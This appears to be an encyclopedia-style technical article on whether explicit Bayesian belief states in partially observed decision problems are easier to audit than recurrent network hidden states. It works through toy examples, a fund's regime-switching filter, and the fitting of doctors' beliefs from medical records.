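# Are explicit belief states easier to inspect than recurrent hidden states in partially observed agents?

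## What are a belief-state policy and a recurrent policy, and what would it take to inspect them?

An agent often has to act without seeing everything that matters. A doctor observes symptoms rather than the disease, and a robot in an office building can reach a junction that looks exactly like the one a floor up. In such cases a single observation is not enough to decide what to do, so the agent needs a memory of what it has observed and done.

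Designers build that memory in two main ways. A *belief-state policy* keeps a probability for each hidden state the world might be in, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, and picks its action from them. A *recurrent policy* keeps a vector of activations inside a neural network, and training determines what the vector holds. Anyone who wants to find out why an agent acted as it did will eventually look at its memory. A number labelled "probability of infection: 0.9" looks far easier to work with than 256 unlabelled numbers, but only because of its label, which could be wrong.

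### A partially observed problem

Caring for a baby makes a convenient example. The caregiver wants to know whether the baby is hungry, cannot see hunger, and can hear crying. *Crying Baby*, a small teaching problem, fills in the parts as follows:

- *States*: hungry or sated.
- *Actions*: feed, sing or ignore.
- *Observations*: crying or quiet.
- *Transition probabilities* $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. Feeding always leaves the baby sated. After singing or ignoring, a sated baby becomes hungry with probability 10%, and a hungry baby stays hungry.
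- *Observation probabilities* $O(o \mid s', a)$, the chance of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. After feeding or ignoring, a hungry baby cries 80% of the time and a sated one 10%. During singing the figures are 90% and zero.
- *Reward* $R(s, a)$: −10 whenever the baby is hungry, a further −5 for the effort of feeding, and −0.5 for singing.

A discount factor of 0.9 makes each step count 0.9 times as much as the one before. Together these parts form a partially observed problem, formally called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so earlier events matter only through their effect on the current state. Hunger in this example is also a *regime*, a hidden condition that changes over time and affects outcomes.

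The caregiver's *belief* $b$ gives each state its posterior probability, meaning its probability given all past actions and observations. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $b(s)$ is the old probability of state $s$. Multiplying it by $T(s' \mid s, a)$ and summing over all the old states gives the probability of having arrived in $s'$, before the caregiver has listened. The factor $O(o \mid s', a)$ then weights this prediction by how likely the observation would be if $s'$ were the true state. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each weighted number by their total makes them add up to one. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, derive the rule in a few lines of basic probability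 and identify the total as $\Pr(o \mid a, b)$, the probability of the observation itself. This update rule is called the *filter*.

Suppose the caregiver starts with a belief in hunger of 0.5, ignores the baby and hears crying. The prediction step raises the belief to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, since a sated baby may have become hungry in the meantime. Multiplying by the probability of crying in each state gives 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 for hungry and 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 for sated. Dividing 0.44 by the total gives a 91% probability of hunger. The caregiver now feeds the baby, which reduces the probability to zero, and then ignores it for three steps, hearing quiet, quiet and crying. The belief in hunger after each step is 2%, 3% and 54%. The last figure is lower than the earlier 91% because the baby was fed recently. If the caregiver then sings and the baby still cries, the belief rises to 100%, because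 in this model a sated baby never cries during a song.

### Why the belief is enough

A summary of the past is a *sufficient statistic* if an agent can choose the best action from that summary alone. The result that the belief is a sufficient statistic goes back to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). According to the survey *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (2021), Åström minimised a cost and arrived at a two-step procedure that estimates the state from the observations and then computes the control from the estimate. He had not assumed any particular form of controller.

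For a finite list of states the argument is short.

1. The expected immediate reward of action $a$ is $\sum_s b(s) R(s,a)$. Two different histories that lead to the same belief give the same figure.
2. The probability of each possible next observation also follows from $b$ and $a$ alone. It is the total that appears in the update.
3. The next belief depends only on $b$, $a$ and $o$, because the update rule has no other inputs.
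4. With one step left, then, the best action depends only on the belief. With $t$ steps left, the best achievable value is

$$V_t(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s) R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a, b)\, V_{t-1}(b') \Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $V_{t-1}$ depends only on the belief, so does everything on the right-hand side, and the induction goes through for any number of steps. Discounting extends it to an unlimited horizon, since very distant steps count for almost nothing. An optimal policy can therefore be a function of the belief alone. *Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information* (2026) restates the finite-horizon result for much more general state spaces and treats it as well established.

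Kaelbling and colleagues require the belief to be "properly computed". In their reformulated problem, the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that a filter built from a correct model gives the true probabilities of the states, so the believed reward equals the real expected reward. A filter built from a wrong model does not guarantee this equality, so the proof of optimality no longer holds.

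The agent also needs the whole distribution, because a best guess leaves out how sure the agent is. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger door, and −1 for listening, which indicates the correct side 85% of the time. With one decision left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one. Otherwise it should listen. The best guess is "left" whether the agent is 55% or 95% sure that the tiger is there, but it should listen in the first case and open the right door in the second.

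An agent's memory can be adequate without storing probabilities. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) calls a summary sufficient when it gives the same probabilities for the current state as the complete history would, and when the agent can update it from its previous value, the last action and the new observation. The belief meets both conditions, and so does any reversible re-encoding of it. In the tiger problem with an unlimited horizon, Kaelbling and colleagues extract an optimal controller that stores no probabilities. It keeps listening until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. Starting from even odds, a lead of two corresponds to a belief of about 97% that the tiger is on that side, so the count and the belief carry the same information, and an observer who knows how to convert between them can read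 either.

### The recurrent policy

For a recurrent policy, nobody has written the conversion table, and there may not be one. The policy consists of two learned functions:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t).$$

The vector $h_t$ is the *recurrent hidden state*. The function $f$ updates it after each observation, and $\pi$ turns it into an action. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, point out that this update and the filter both take the previous memory, the last action and the new observation, and return the new memory. A designer derives the filter from $T$ and $O$, whereas training finds $f$ by adjusting the network's weights to increase the reward the agent collects. In the basic method, no part of the training objective refers to hidden states of the world or to their probabilities.

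The main attraction of training on reward is that it can do without a model of the environment. Real caregivers do not have a table with 80% and 10% in it, and *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) notes that exact inference requires the dynamics, the observation probabilities and the reward function. An agent trained on reward needs none of these. It tries actions, records the rewards that follow, and shifts its policy towards the better actions. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction of improvement without differentiating through the environment's dynamics. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) presents the theorem as the basis of a large family of such methods.

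The other reason is that computing exact beliefs can take too much computation. A world described by twenty yes-or-no variables has about a million states, and a full transition table for a single action would have about a trillion entries. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) says that computing the belief exactly is impractical for this reason, which is fair for most problems that deep reinforcement learning takes on but untrue of the baby example. A recurrent policy requires changing only a few lines of code in a standard algorithm. Ni and colleagues found that, with careful choices of architecture and settings, it beat more specialised methods on 18 of 21 environments, in both the experience it needed and its final performance.

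A recurrent network's fixed-size memory vector limits how much of the past it can hold, and the network must process its inputs one after another, as *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) notes. Some agents instead use a transformer, which can use stored activations from many earlier steps. This eases the memory limit and gives an inspector more to examine.

The hidden-state vector is usually interpreted as an approximation of the belief. Theory alone doesn't settle how far that is true, but experiments on trained networks provide evidence. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that a recurrent policy needs only the part of the belief on which the best action depends. They identify this part as the value gradient, which measures how steeply the expected future cost changes as the state changes. In the classic case of linear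 dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, they show that a hidden state can equal $P\hat{x}$, where $\hat{x}$ is the estimated state and the matrix $P$ converts it into sensitivities of cost. Someone who read this vector as an estimate of position would get the units wrong, even if the controller was working perfectly.

Recurrence alone does not make a memory opaque, since the exact filter is also recurrent. In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) construct a linear recurrent memory with one unit per state of the world. When state transitions are deterministic, this memory exactly reproduces the unnormalised logarithms of the belief, which the softmax function converts back into probabilities. But Zhao and colleagues knew what each unit stood for because they built the memory by hand from the problem's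 known probabilities, and training on reward alone does not provide that information.

### Four checks

"Inspectable" has several senses, and an agent may be inspectable in one but not another. The four checks used here to distinguish them are original to this reference.

The *meaning* check is whether each number refers to a known thing. The belief in hunger passes because the designer fixed what it refers to before the agent ran. The tiger count also passes, so the numbers don't have to be probabilities. An activation in a trained network has no known referent at first. Investigators can search for one with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the activations. A successful probe shows that the quantity can be recovered from the activations, but not what else they contain.

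*Accuracy* is whether the number matches the correct posterior, which Bayes' rule gives under the true transition and observation probabilities. A clear number can still be inaccurate. If sated babies cry 40% of the time rather than 10%, the first bout of crying in the example justifies a 71% belief in hunger, but a caregiver with the original table will still report 91%. Where nobody knows the true probabilities, a weaker test is *calibration*, which requires, for example, that the baby was hungry on about 90% of the occasions when the stated belief was 90%. It is weaker because a caregiver who ignores the crying and always states the long-run frequency of hunger would also be calibrated.

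*Completeness* means that the policy receives information about the past only through the belief. Once the belief is fixed, the rest of the history should not affect the action. A caregiver who also consults the time since the last feed fails this check, because they may act differently at the same displayed probability for reasons the display omits. The belief itself can also carry extra information. When a learned network produces the numbers, they may contain information that their labels do not describe, which is called *leakage*. An exact filter prevents this because its formula determines every digit.

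The check for *use* is whether changing the number changes the action as a known rule predicts. In the tiger problem with one decision left, raising the belief that the tiger is behind one door from 85% to 95% should switch the action from listening to opening the other door. This check is needed because an agent could compute and display an accurate posterior but choose its actions from something else. Its posterior would still pass the checks for meaning and accuracy.

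### The belief is only the input

Kaelbling and colleagues divide a belief-state agent into a state estimator, which is the filter, and a policy, which maps the belief to an action. Explicit beliefs make the estimator's output readable but don't make the policy any more readable, and the policy may be anything from a pair of thresholds to a large neural network.

An exact solution at least gives the policy a known form. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) describes finding an optimal policy as dividing the space of beliefs into regions, each with its own best action. With two states, the regions are intervals on a line, and anyone can check the tiger problem's 10% and 90% cut-offs by hand. With three states, they are patches of a triangle. With thirty states, they lie in a 29-dimensional space and can't be drawn, and over an unlimited horizon the function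 that defines them may have infinitely many flat pieces. The textbook chapter *Beliefs* (2022) points out that the belief is continuous even when there are few states, which makes exact solution hard in general.

Designers can avoid that computation by training a network to map beliefs to actions. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes such an agent, built on an RWKV-type recurrent network. Instead of the usual hidden state, its policy receives two labelled quantities, $\mu_t$ for what the agent believes and $\Sigma_t$ for how uncertain it is. Together they form a *belief layer*, a learned part of a network that is meant to hold a belief for the policy to use. The labels indicate what the quantities are supposed to mean, but Bayes' rule does not guarantee their accuracy, because they come from learned recurrences rather than from a filter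 with known probabilities. The part that turns them into an action is also a network, so an inspector running the use check has no written rule for predicting the action and can only alter the belief and see which action results.

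## What can an auditor check when the policy acts on an exact posterior, and when does that mislead?

When a designer has written down both the filter and the rule that turns beliefs into actions, an auditor can work out from the log of past observations alone what the agent should have believed and done at each step, without altering the belief and watching what happens. This works very well in a small example with two regimes, but if the alarm in that example is broken, the agent passes the whole audit while losing money.

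### Two regimes and an alarm

A fund owns a risky asset in a market that is either calm or stressed. From one step to the next, a calm market stays calm with probability 0.95 and a stressed market stays stressed with probability 0.90. The fund cannot see which state the market is in, but it has an alarm that sounds with probability 0.2 in a calm market and 0.7 in a stressed one. At each step, after observing whether the alarm sounds, the fund either holds the asset, which pays +1 in calm and −4 in stress, or hedges, which pays 0 in both. Its actions affect neither the market nor the alarm. It learns its payoffs only at the end, so it cannot use them to infer the market's state before then.

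Let $b$ be the fund's belief that the market is stressed. Holding has an expected payoff of

$$(1-b)\cdot 1 + b\cdot(-4) = 1 - 5b,$$

which beats hedging when $b$ is below 0.2. In most partially observed problems it is not enough to compare immediate payoffs, because an action can change the state or bring in information. Listening at the tiger's door, for example, costs 1 now and pays off later. The fund, however, faces the same future regimes and the same future alarms whichever action it takes, so the future term in the value equation is equal for both actions and cancels. The best rule is therefore to hold below 0.2 and hedge above it, for any horizon and any discount factor.

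For this market the general belief update shrinks to a prediction and a correction. The predicted probability of stress is $b^- = 0.90\,b + 0.05\,(1-b) = 0.05 + 0.85\,b$, and the new belief is

$$b_{\text{alarm}} = \frac{0.7\,b^-}{0.2 + 0.5\,b^-}, \qquad b_{\text{silence}} = \frac{0.3\,b^-}{0.8 - 0.5\,b^-}.$$

Suppose the fund starts with a belief of 0.10, hears the alarm, and then has a silent step. It hedges and then goes back to holding:

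| Step | Observation | Predicted P(stressed) | New belief | Action | Had the other observation come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 13.5% | 35.3% | hedge | 5.5%, hold |
| 2 | silence | 35.0% | 16.8% | hold | 65.4%, hedge |

### Working through the log

An auditor can recompute every number in the table from the starting belief, the observations and the model's probabilities. For the first step, 0.7 × 0.135 = 0.0945 and 0.2 × 0.865 = 0.173, and 0.0945 divided by their sum is 0.353. If the logged figure differs, either the software has a bug or something other than the filter produced the number. The auditor can also check the actions against the written rule. If the fund had hedged at 16.8%, that rule could not have been the whole policy, and the auditor would know to look for another input.

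The last column shows whether different information would have changed the decision, which people often ask when a decision goes badly. Here it would have, at both steps. This answer is exact for a single step. Beyond that, the auditor has to guess which observations would have come next, a guess that can't be checked against the log.

The threshold of 0.2 is more useful once the auditor translates it into alarms and silence. An alarm multiplies the odds of stress by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and silence multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A belief of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.25. Working backwards through the prediction step, the auditor finds that an alarm leads to a hedge whenever the previous belief was above about 2%, and silence leads to holding whenever it was below about 41%. From a start of 0.10, unbroken silence never takes the belief below 2.9%, so every alarm triggers a hedge. Unbroken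 alarms never take it above 96%, and from there three silent steps bring it to just under 20%. The auditor can therefore describe the whole policy without probabilities, so a trader who doesn't know Bayes' rule could judge whether it is sensible. The policy hedges on any alarm and returns to holding after one to three silent steps, depending on how many alarms came before.

An auditor can also easily check how much a decision depends on a doubtful parameter. If the alarm catches only 55% of stressed steps rather than 70%, the two beliefs in the table become 30.0% and 19.8%, and neither action changes, so the decision to resume holding would stand despite a fairly large error in the alarm's sensitivity. At 50%, however, the second belief rises to 20.2%, and the fund should have kept its hedge.

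### The same filter in continuous time

Financial data arrive as a noisy stream, and models of such data usually let the regime change at any moment. The filter for this case is called the *Wonham filter*. Gao, Lv and He (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Dividend Optimization in Partially Observed Regime-Switching Diffusion Model*, use it for an insurer that has to decide how fast to pay dividends. The insurer's surplus grows at an average rate $\mu_1$ in a bull market and $\mu_2$ in a bear market, with noise of size $\sigma$ on top. The insurer sees the surplus but not the regime. Its belief $p$, here the probability of the good regime, follows

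$$dp = \big(q_{21}(1-p) - q_{12}\,p\big)\,dt + \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sigma}\,p(1-p)\,d\widehat{W},$$

where $q_{12}$ is the rate of switching from bull to bear and $q_{21}$ the rate of switching back.

Like the fund's update, the equation has a prediction and a correction. The $dt$ term is the prediction. Without news, it pulls the belief towards $q_{21}/(q_{12}+q_{21})$, the long-run share of time the market spends in the bull regime. The other term is the correction. In it, $d\widehat{W}$ is the *innovation*, the growth of the surplus before dividends minus the growth the current belief predicts, all divided by $\sigma$. An innovation moves the belief more when the difference between the two regimes is large relative to the noise. Its effect is largest when $p$ is one half and almost zero when the insurer is nearly certain.

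Acting on this belief does not lower the best achievable value, and this holds well beyond the insurer's problem. Confortola and Fuhrman (2026), in *Partially observed controlled Markov chains and optimal control of the Wonham filter*, allow any finite number of regimes and let the actions change the switching rates. They prove that the original problem is equivalent to a fully observed one whose state is the filter's output. The filter's unnormalised weights follow an equation that is linear in their current values, so an auditor with the record of observations and actions can recompute them fairly easily. The optimal policy is harder to obtain. Confortola and Fuhrman characterise the optimal value as the unique solution of a nonlinear differential equation, using a generalised notion of solution because a smooth one may not exist.

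The insurer's log has to record a little more than the fund's. If the insurer could see the regime, its best policy would be to pay dividends at the maximum rate when its surplus is above that regime's cut-off and nothing when it is below. With the regime hidden, the policy depends on both the surplus and the belief, and Gao and colleagues also make it random so that the learning algorithm tries different actions. High dividends become more likely when an extra unit of surplus is worth less than a unit paid out today. Identical beliefs can therefore lead to different dividends, but the program uses a formula to convert a uniform random number into a dividend rate, so an auditor who has that number can still reproduce the action. The auditor also has to know how the program divides time into steps. A naive step-by-step version of the filter can produce "probabilities" outside the range from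 0 to 1, and Gao and colleagues avoid this by updating the logarithms of $p$ and $1-p$ and then rescaling.

A more serious difference is that the fund knew its probabilities, while the insurer has to estimate $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$, $\sigma$ and the switching rates from historical data before it can run the filter.

### A dead alarm

Suppose that the market is stressed but the fund's alarm is broken and never sounds. The filter is still built on a 70% chance that the alarm sounds at each step in a stressed market, so each silent step lowers the probability it assigns to stress. That probability falls from 10% to 5.5%, then 3.9%, then 3.3%, and settles near 3%. It goes no lower because the model includes a 5% chance at each step that a calm market becomes stressed. The fund holds throughout and loses 4 per step, although its expected gain under this belief is about 0.85 per step.

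The audit finds no errors. The recomputed beliefs match the log exactly, every action follows the rule, and the threshold is set correctly. The counterfactual check is the most misleading because its result is reassuring. It correctly shows that the fund would have hedged if the alarm had sounded, but the alarm could not have sounded.

The audit fails here because it takes the model's probabilities as given. The proof that a policy can safely act on the belief does the same, since Kaelbling and colleagues require a filter built from a correct model. Recomputing the belief tests only whether it follows from the model and the observations. Of the four checks, the belief still passes completeness and use when the alarm is dead, but it fails accuracy. If nobody repairs the alarm, the market will still be stressed a third of the time in the long run, while the fund reports a 3% probability of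 stress at every step. Holding at every step then loses an average of two thirds of a unit per step, whereas always hedging would lose nothing.

### Checking the predictions

At each update, the filter divides by a total, which is the probability its model gave to the observation. An auditor can test the model by collecting these totals from the log and comparing its predictions with what happened. For the fund, starting at 0.10, the first silent step has a probability of 0.73, and later ones have about 0.76 each. A working alarm would therefore stay silent for the first twenty steps with a probability of about 0.004, or about once in 240 attempts.

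That figure is easy to misuse because any particular sequence of twenty alarms and silences is improbable. Unbroken silence is the most probable of the million or so possible sequences, so a monitor that flagged only improbable sequences would rate the dead alarm's log as the most ordinary one. The number of alarms reveals the fault, because under the model the expected number in twenty steps is six or seven and the probability of none is 0.004.

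The 0.004 figure applies only to twenty steps chosen in advance. A thousand-step log from an alarm that is working properly has roughly an even chance of containing twenty silent steps in a row somewhere, so an auditor who searches the whole log for the longest silence needs a much stricter standard.

A justified suspicion is a reason to inspect the alarm, but it doesn't settle whether the fund should hedge in the meantime. Twenty silent steps could mean that the alarm is dead. They could also mean that it sounds in only 5% of calm steps rather than 20%, in which case a calm market would produce this silence 36% of the time and holding would be the right action.

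A designer can add a particular fault to the model as another hidden condition. Suppose the fund starts with a probability of one in a thousand that the alarm is dead. After twenty silent steps, Bayes' rule raises this to about 19%. If the alarm is dead, silence is no evidence of calm, and the belief in stress drifts up towards one third. Averaging over both possibilities, the fund holds for 26 silent steps and hedges on the 27th. This is better than never hedging and requires one extra number, but it helps only with faults that somebody thought of beforehand.

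An auditor can check the Wonham filter by testing its innovations. If the insurer's model is right, then $\widehat{W}$ is a standard Brownian motion, a result that Gao and colleagues take from filtering theory. The innovations over separate periods should therefore be independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a variance equal to the length of the period. A mean that drifts from zero suggests that the growth rates are wrong, and a correlation between successive innovations suggests that the filter is responding too slowly to the data.

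Some errors don't show up in the predictions. Suppose someone has wired the fund's alarm to a different market with the same switching probabilities. The alarms then follow exactly the patterns that the model predicts, so every test passes, however long it runs, even though the belief is accurately tracking the wrong market's regime. Robots can have the same problem. *Motion Planning in Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces (M3P)* (Agarwal, Tamjidi and Chakravorty, 2015) considers a "kidnapped" robot, one that somebody has moved without its sensors registering the move. An earlier method widened the robot's uncertainty so that the filter could absorb large innovations, which worked as long as the robot could tell places apart. But in a building with four identical rooms, a robot carried from one room to the same spot in another gets the laser scan it predicted, so its innovations stay small and don't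 reveal that its position estimate is wrong.

A record of alarms, however long, can't reveal errors in the payoffs either, because the filter never uses them. If holding through stress costs 9 rather than 4, the threshold should be 0.1, and the fund should have kept its hedge when the posterior was 16.8%.

### Regimes without fixed labels

In the fund's problem, the designer defined "stressed". When an algorithm finds the regimes in historical data, it returns two sets of parameters that someone then has to name. The data can't determine the names, because swapping the labels "calm" and "stressed" along with all their parameters doesn't change the probability of any sequence of alarms. This is harmless if someone checks the names after each new estimate. A more troubling problem is that different estimation methods find regimes that behave differently.

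Gao and colleagues compared two methods on simulated data, where they knew the truth. They generated 100 paths of twenty years each and estimated the parameters from every path. One method is a rule of thumb. It calls the market a bull market when the surplus has risen by more than a set amount over the past 252 trading days, calls it a bear market when the surplus has fallen by more than that amount, and measures growth and duration within each group. The other is the EM algorithm, a standard procedure that alternates between guessing the hidden regimes and re-estimating the parameters. The average estimates, per year, were:

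| | Growth in bull market | Growth in bear market | Switching rate, bull to bear | Switching rate, bear to bull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 2.89 |
| Rule of thumb | 1.13 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 3.07 |
| EM algorithm | 1.33 | 0.73 | 1.76 | 3.59 |

The inverse of a switching rate is the average length of a regime. Bull markets in this simulation actually last 2.8 years on average. The rule of thumb's average rate implies one year, and the EM algorithm's implies about seven months. Three insurers using these three models could all report "90% bull market" but expect that market to last for quite different lengths of time. Gao and colleagues attribute the EM result to the low signal-to-noise ratio. The difference in growth between the regimes is about a seventh of the noise in a single day, so the algorithm counts some of the noise as regime changes.

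An auditor would be slow to detect this from prediction errors. Both methods estimated the noise level almost perfectly, at 0.300, so both would pass a test of the variance. The growth rates, which distinguish the regimes, are much harder to test. The rule of thumb's estimate of the bear market's growth is off by 0.31, and that error would take about 3.7 years of bear market to build up to twice the standard deviation of the accumulated noise. Bear markets take up 11% of the time in this simulation, so the auditor would need about 34 years of data, even if they knew which days to count.

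Gao and colleagues conclude that estimation error has only a limited effect on the filter, because the belief from the true parameters and the belief from the rule-of-thumb estimates stay close together when plotted. Their other figures suggest a larger effect, including on decisions. With estimated parameters, the average belief in a bull market fell from 88% to 84%, and its variance fell by more than 40%. In tests on 100,000 new paths, one version of their learned policy had an average value of 4.35 with the true filter, close to the benchmark of 4.36, but only 4.13 with the estimated filter. When they also steered the learning towards the estimated parameters, the value dropped to 3.94.

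These scores depend on the filter's belief as well as on the dividends. The model discounts future dividends at 10% in a bull market and 30% in a bear market, and uses the belief to mix the two rates. A more pessimistic belief therefore lowers the score even if the insurer pays the same dividends. A belief that moves less also makes the score steadier. The ratio of the score's mean to its standard deviation rose from 31 to 46 when the estimated parameters replaced the true ones, so an auditor who judged the two filters by that ratio would choose the one with the wrong parameters.

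### Summaries that hide a second peak

With two regimes, a single number gives the whole belief. But a robot's belief about its position may assign probabilities to thousands of places, too many to read at every step. The usual summary is a mean and a variance, or just the most likely position, and either can leave out the information the agent needs most.

Suppose a robot knows it is at one end of a ten-metre corridor, with each end equally likely. The mean and standard deviation of its position are both five metres. A second robot whose belief is a normal distribution can have the same mean and standard deviation, but it puts 38% of the probability within two and a half metres of the midpoint, where the first robot knows it cannot be. A log that records only the mean and standard deviation would be the same for both robots. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the mean of several peaks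 may even lie inside an obstacle.

In *Finding Approximate POMDP Solutions Through Belief Compression* (Roy, Gordon and Thrun, 2011), a simulated robot started with a belief split between two places in a corridor. It received a reward of 1,000 for announcing its arrival at the goal and a penalty of 1,000 for announcing it anywhere else. A controller that acted on the most likely position could not determine which way the robot was facing, and it announced arrival in the wrong place about half the time. A policy that took account of both peaks of the belief drove the robot past the goal to a laboratory door, used the door to determine which way the robot was facing, and then drove it back. An auditor who saw only the most likely position would have taken the detour for a mistake.

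A correct belief also doesn't help if the policy uses only part of it. In another experiment by Roy and colleagues, a robot searches for a person who has wandered off in a building. One controller always sends the robot to the person's most likely location. In a run that they picked because it goes badly, the robot is looking inside a room when the person slips unseen into a corridor it has already searched. The belief included this possibility all along, but the controller had no means of acting on it, so an auditor who checked only the filter would have found nothing wrong.

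Agarwal and colleagues use a better summary, a list of separate peaks, each with its own position, spread and weight. Their planner works out one plan per peak and picks the plan that should rule out the most peaks, with a penalty for collisions. An auditor can read this list quite easily, but it is no longer an exact posterior, because the program deletes any peak whose weight falls below 1%. In the log, a deleted peak looks the same as one that never existed.

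Roy and colleagues instead compress the belief into a few learned features. On a map of 20,230 cells, six features of the type they propose reproduced a belief better than forty features from ordinary principal components analysis, the standard method for such compression. Compression makes the planner much faster, but the auditor is back to reading an unlabelled vector. The auditor can still expand the features into a full map of probabilities and measure how far this map is from the original belief. This check is possible because the agent still computes the original belief, which agents with a learned belief layer often don't.

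### Rules with many pieces

The fund's rule is unusually easy to audit because it consists of one threshold. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, Smallwood and Sondik (1973) showed the general form of optimal rules when the number of remaining steps is finite. The best achievable payoff is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the state probabilities, so its graph consists of flat pieces that together form a bowl.

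A plan specifies the action to take now and a further plan for each observation that might follow. A plan's expected reward is the average of its expected reward in each state, weighted by the belief, so it is a linear function of the belief. The agent chooses the best plan for its current belief, so its best expected reward is the maximum of several linear functions, which is a convex function made of linear pieces. Each piece corresponds to one plan, and that plan's first action is optimal for the beliefs the piece covers.

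With two steps left, the fund has eight possible plans, because it chooses between two actions now, after an alarm and after silence. Four of these plans are best for some belief, and the boundaries between them lie at about 2%, 20% and 41%. The current action changes only at 20%. At 2% and 41%, the limits found in the auditor's backward calculation, the response to the next observation changes. So the value function can have many more pieces than the rule has thresholds, and counting pieces exaggerates how complicated the policy is.

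The number of plans still grows very quickly. According to *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, one more step turns $n$ plans into $U n^Y$, where $U$ is the number of actions and $Y$ the number of observations. With two of each, the number of plans over the first five steps is 2, 8, 128, 32,768 and over two billion. Most of these plans are usually worse than some other plan at every belief, and an algorithm can delete them, but finding each one requires solving a separate optimisation problem. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) reports that with clever deletion the number of plans often seems to grow exponentially with the horizon, rather than doubly exponentially as in the worst case. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* notes that the planning problem is hard in theory as well as in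 practice, and harder still when the horizon is infinite.

An auditor can still check individual decisions made by a rule with 30,000 pieces. For any belief in the log, a computer can quickly evaluate all 30,000 linear functions, confirm that the agent took the best action, and report how close the runner-up was. It can also repeat the calculation with a different observation. But the auditor can't survey the whole rule, as they could with "hedge on any alarm". The agent may do something worrying in a small region of beliefs, and nobody will find that region by reading the list of functions.

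For some problems, the optimal policy is provably simple. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* gives conditions on the model under which the optimal action moves in only one direction as the belief gets worse. One of its examples is a machine that wears out invisibly, which the owner can keep using or replace. With two states and two actions, such a policy has a single switching point, so an auditor needs to check only one number. *Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs* (2026) proves a similar result for systems that the agent can restart and whose state it observes only immediately after a restart. Between restarts, the belief depends only on the last observed state and the time since then. Under natural conditions, there is an optimal policy with one critical waiting time for each such state, so an auditor can check the policy against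 a table of waiting times without looking at beliefs.

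## Do experts find decisions easier to follow when shown as beliefs?

The fund's auditor had the filter and the decision rule in writing, but no such document exists for a doctor. Medical records contain what the doctor observed and ordered, so anyone who wants to explain the orders by the doctor's beliefs has to infer those beliefs from the records. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2021) does this with a method called INTERPOLE. When asked, clinicians preferred the result to the raw records. Their preference doesn't show whether displayed beliefs help people catch mistakes. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment with a simulated robot.

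### Fitting a belief to recorded decisions

INTERPOLE assumes that the doctor updates a belief by the same rule as the filter, with transition probabilities $T$, observation probabilities $O$ and a starting belief $b_1$. These numbers describe the doctor's thinking, so they may differ from how the disease and the tests really behave. The second part of the model turns the belief into an action. Each action $a$ has its own point $\mu_a$ in the space of beliefs, and the doctor chooses it with probability

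$$\pi(a \mid b) = \frac{e^{-\eta \lVert b-\mu_a \rVert^2}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\eta \lVert b-\mu_{a'} \rVert^2}}.$$

An action becomes less likely the further the belief is from that action's point. With three disease states, the possible beliefs fill a triangle with one corner per state. On the boundary halfway between two actions' points, the doctor is equally likely to choose either action. A large $\eta$ makes the switch at the boundary abrupt, and $\eta = 0$ makes all choices random. The formula can describe a doctor who makes poor choices as well as one who makes good ones.

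The fitting algorithm estimates all of these quantities at once. It works much like the EM algorithm that estimated the insurer's regimes, except that each adjustment has to raise the joint probability of the recorded observations and actions. Including the actions makes this a model of the doctor, since a model fitted to the observations alone would describe only the patients.

### Scans for Alzheimer's disease

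Hüyük and colleagues applied the method to patients from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a research database with visits every six months. They started with 1,737 patients and had 1,626 after dropping irregular visits, typically with three visits each. The three states are normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. At each visit, the doctor has a score from a dementia rating scale and decides whether to order an MRI.

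The fitted model allows checks much like those on the fund's log. Hüyük and colleagues counted a diagnosis as late if a doctor skipped a scan that was the more likely choice under the fitted policy, and a later scan raised the belief in one state to at least 90%. This happened to 6.5% of patients. They argue that in one case the doctor could have known about the impairment 12 months earlier. They also counted a scan as uninformative if no possible result would have changed the belief much. That applied to 19% of all scans and 26% of scans for patients who had signs of impairment at their first visit.

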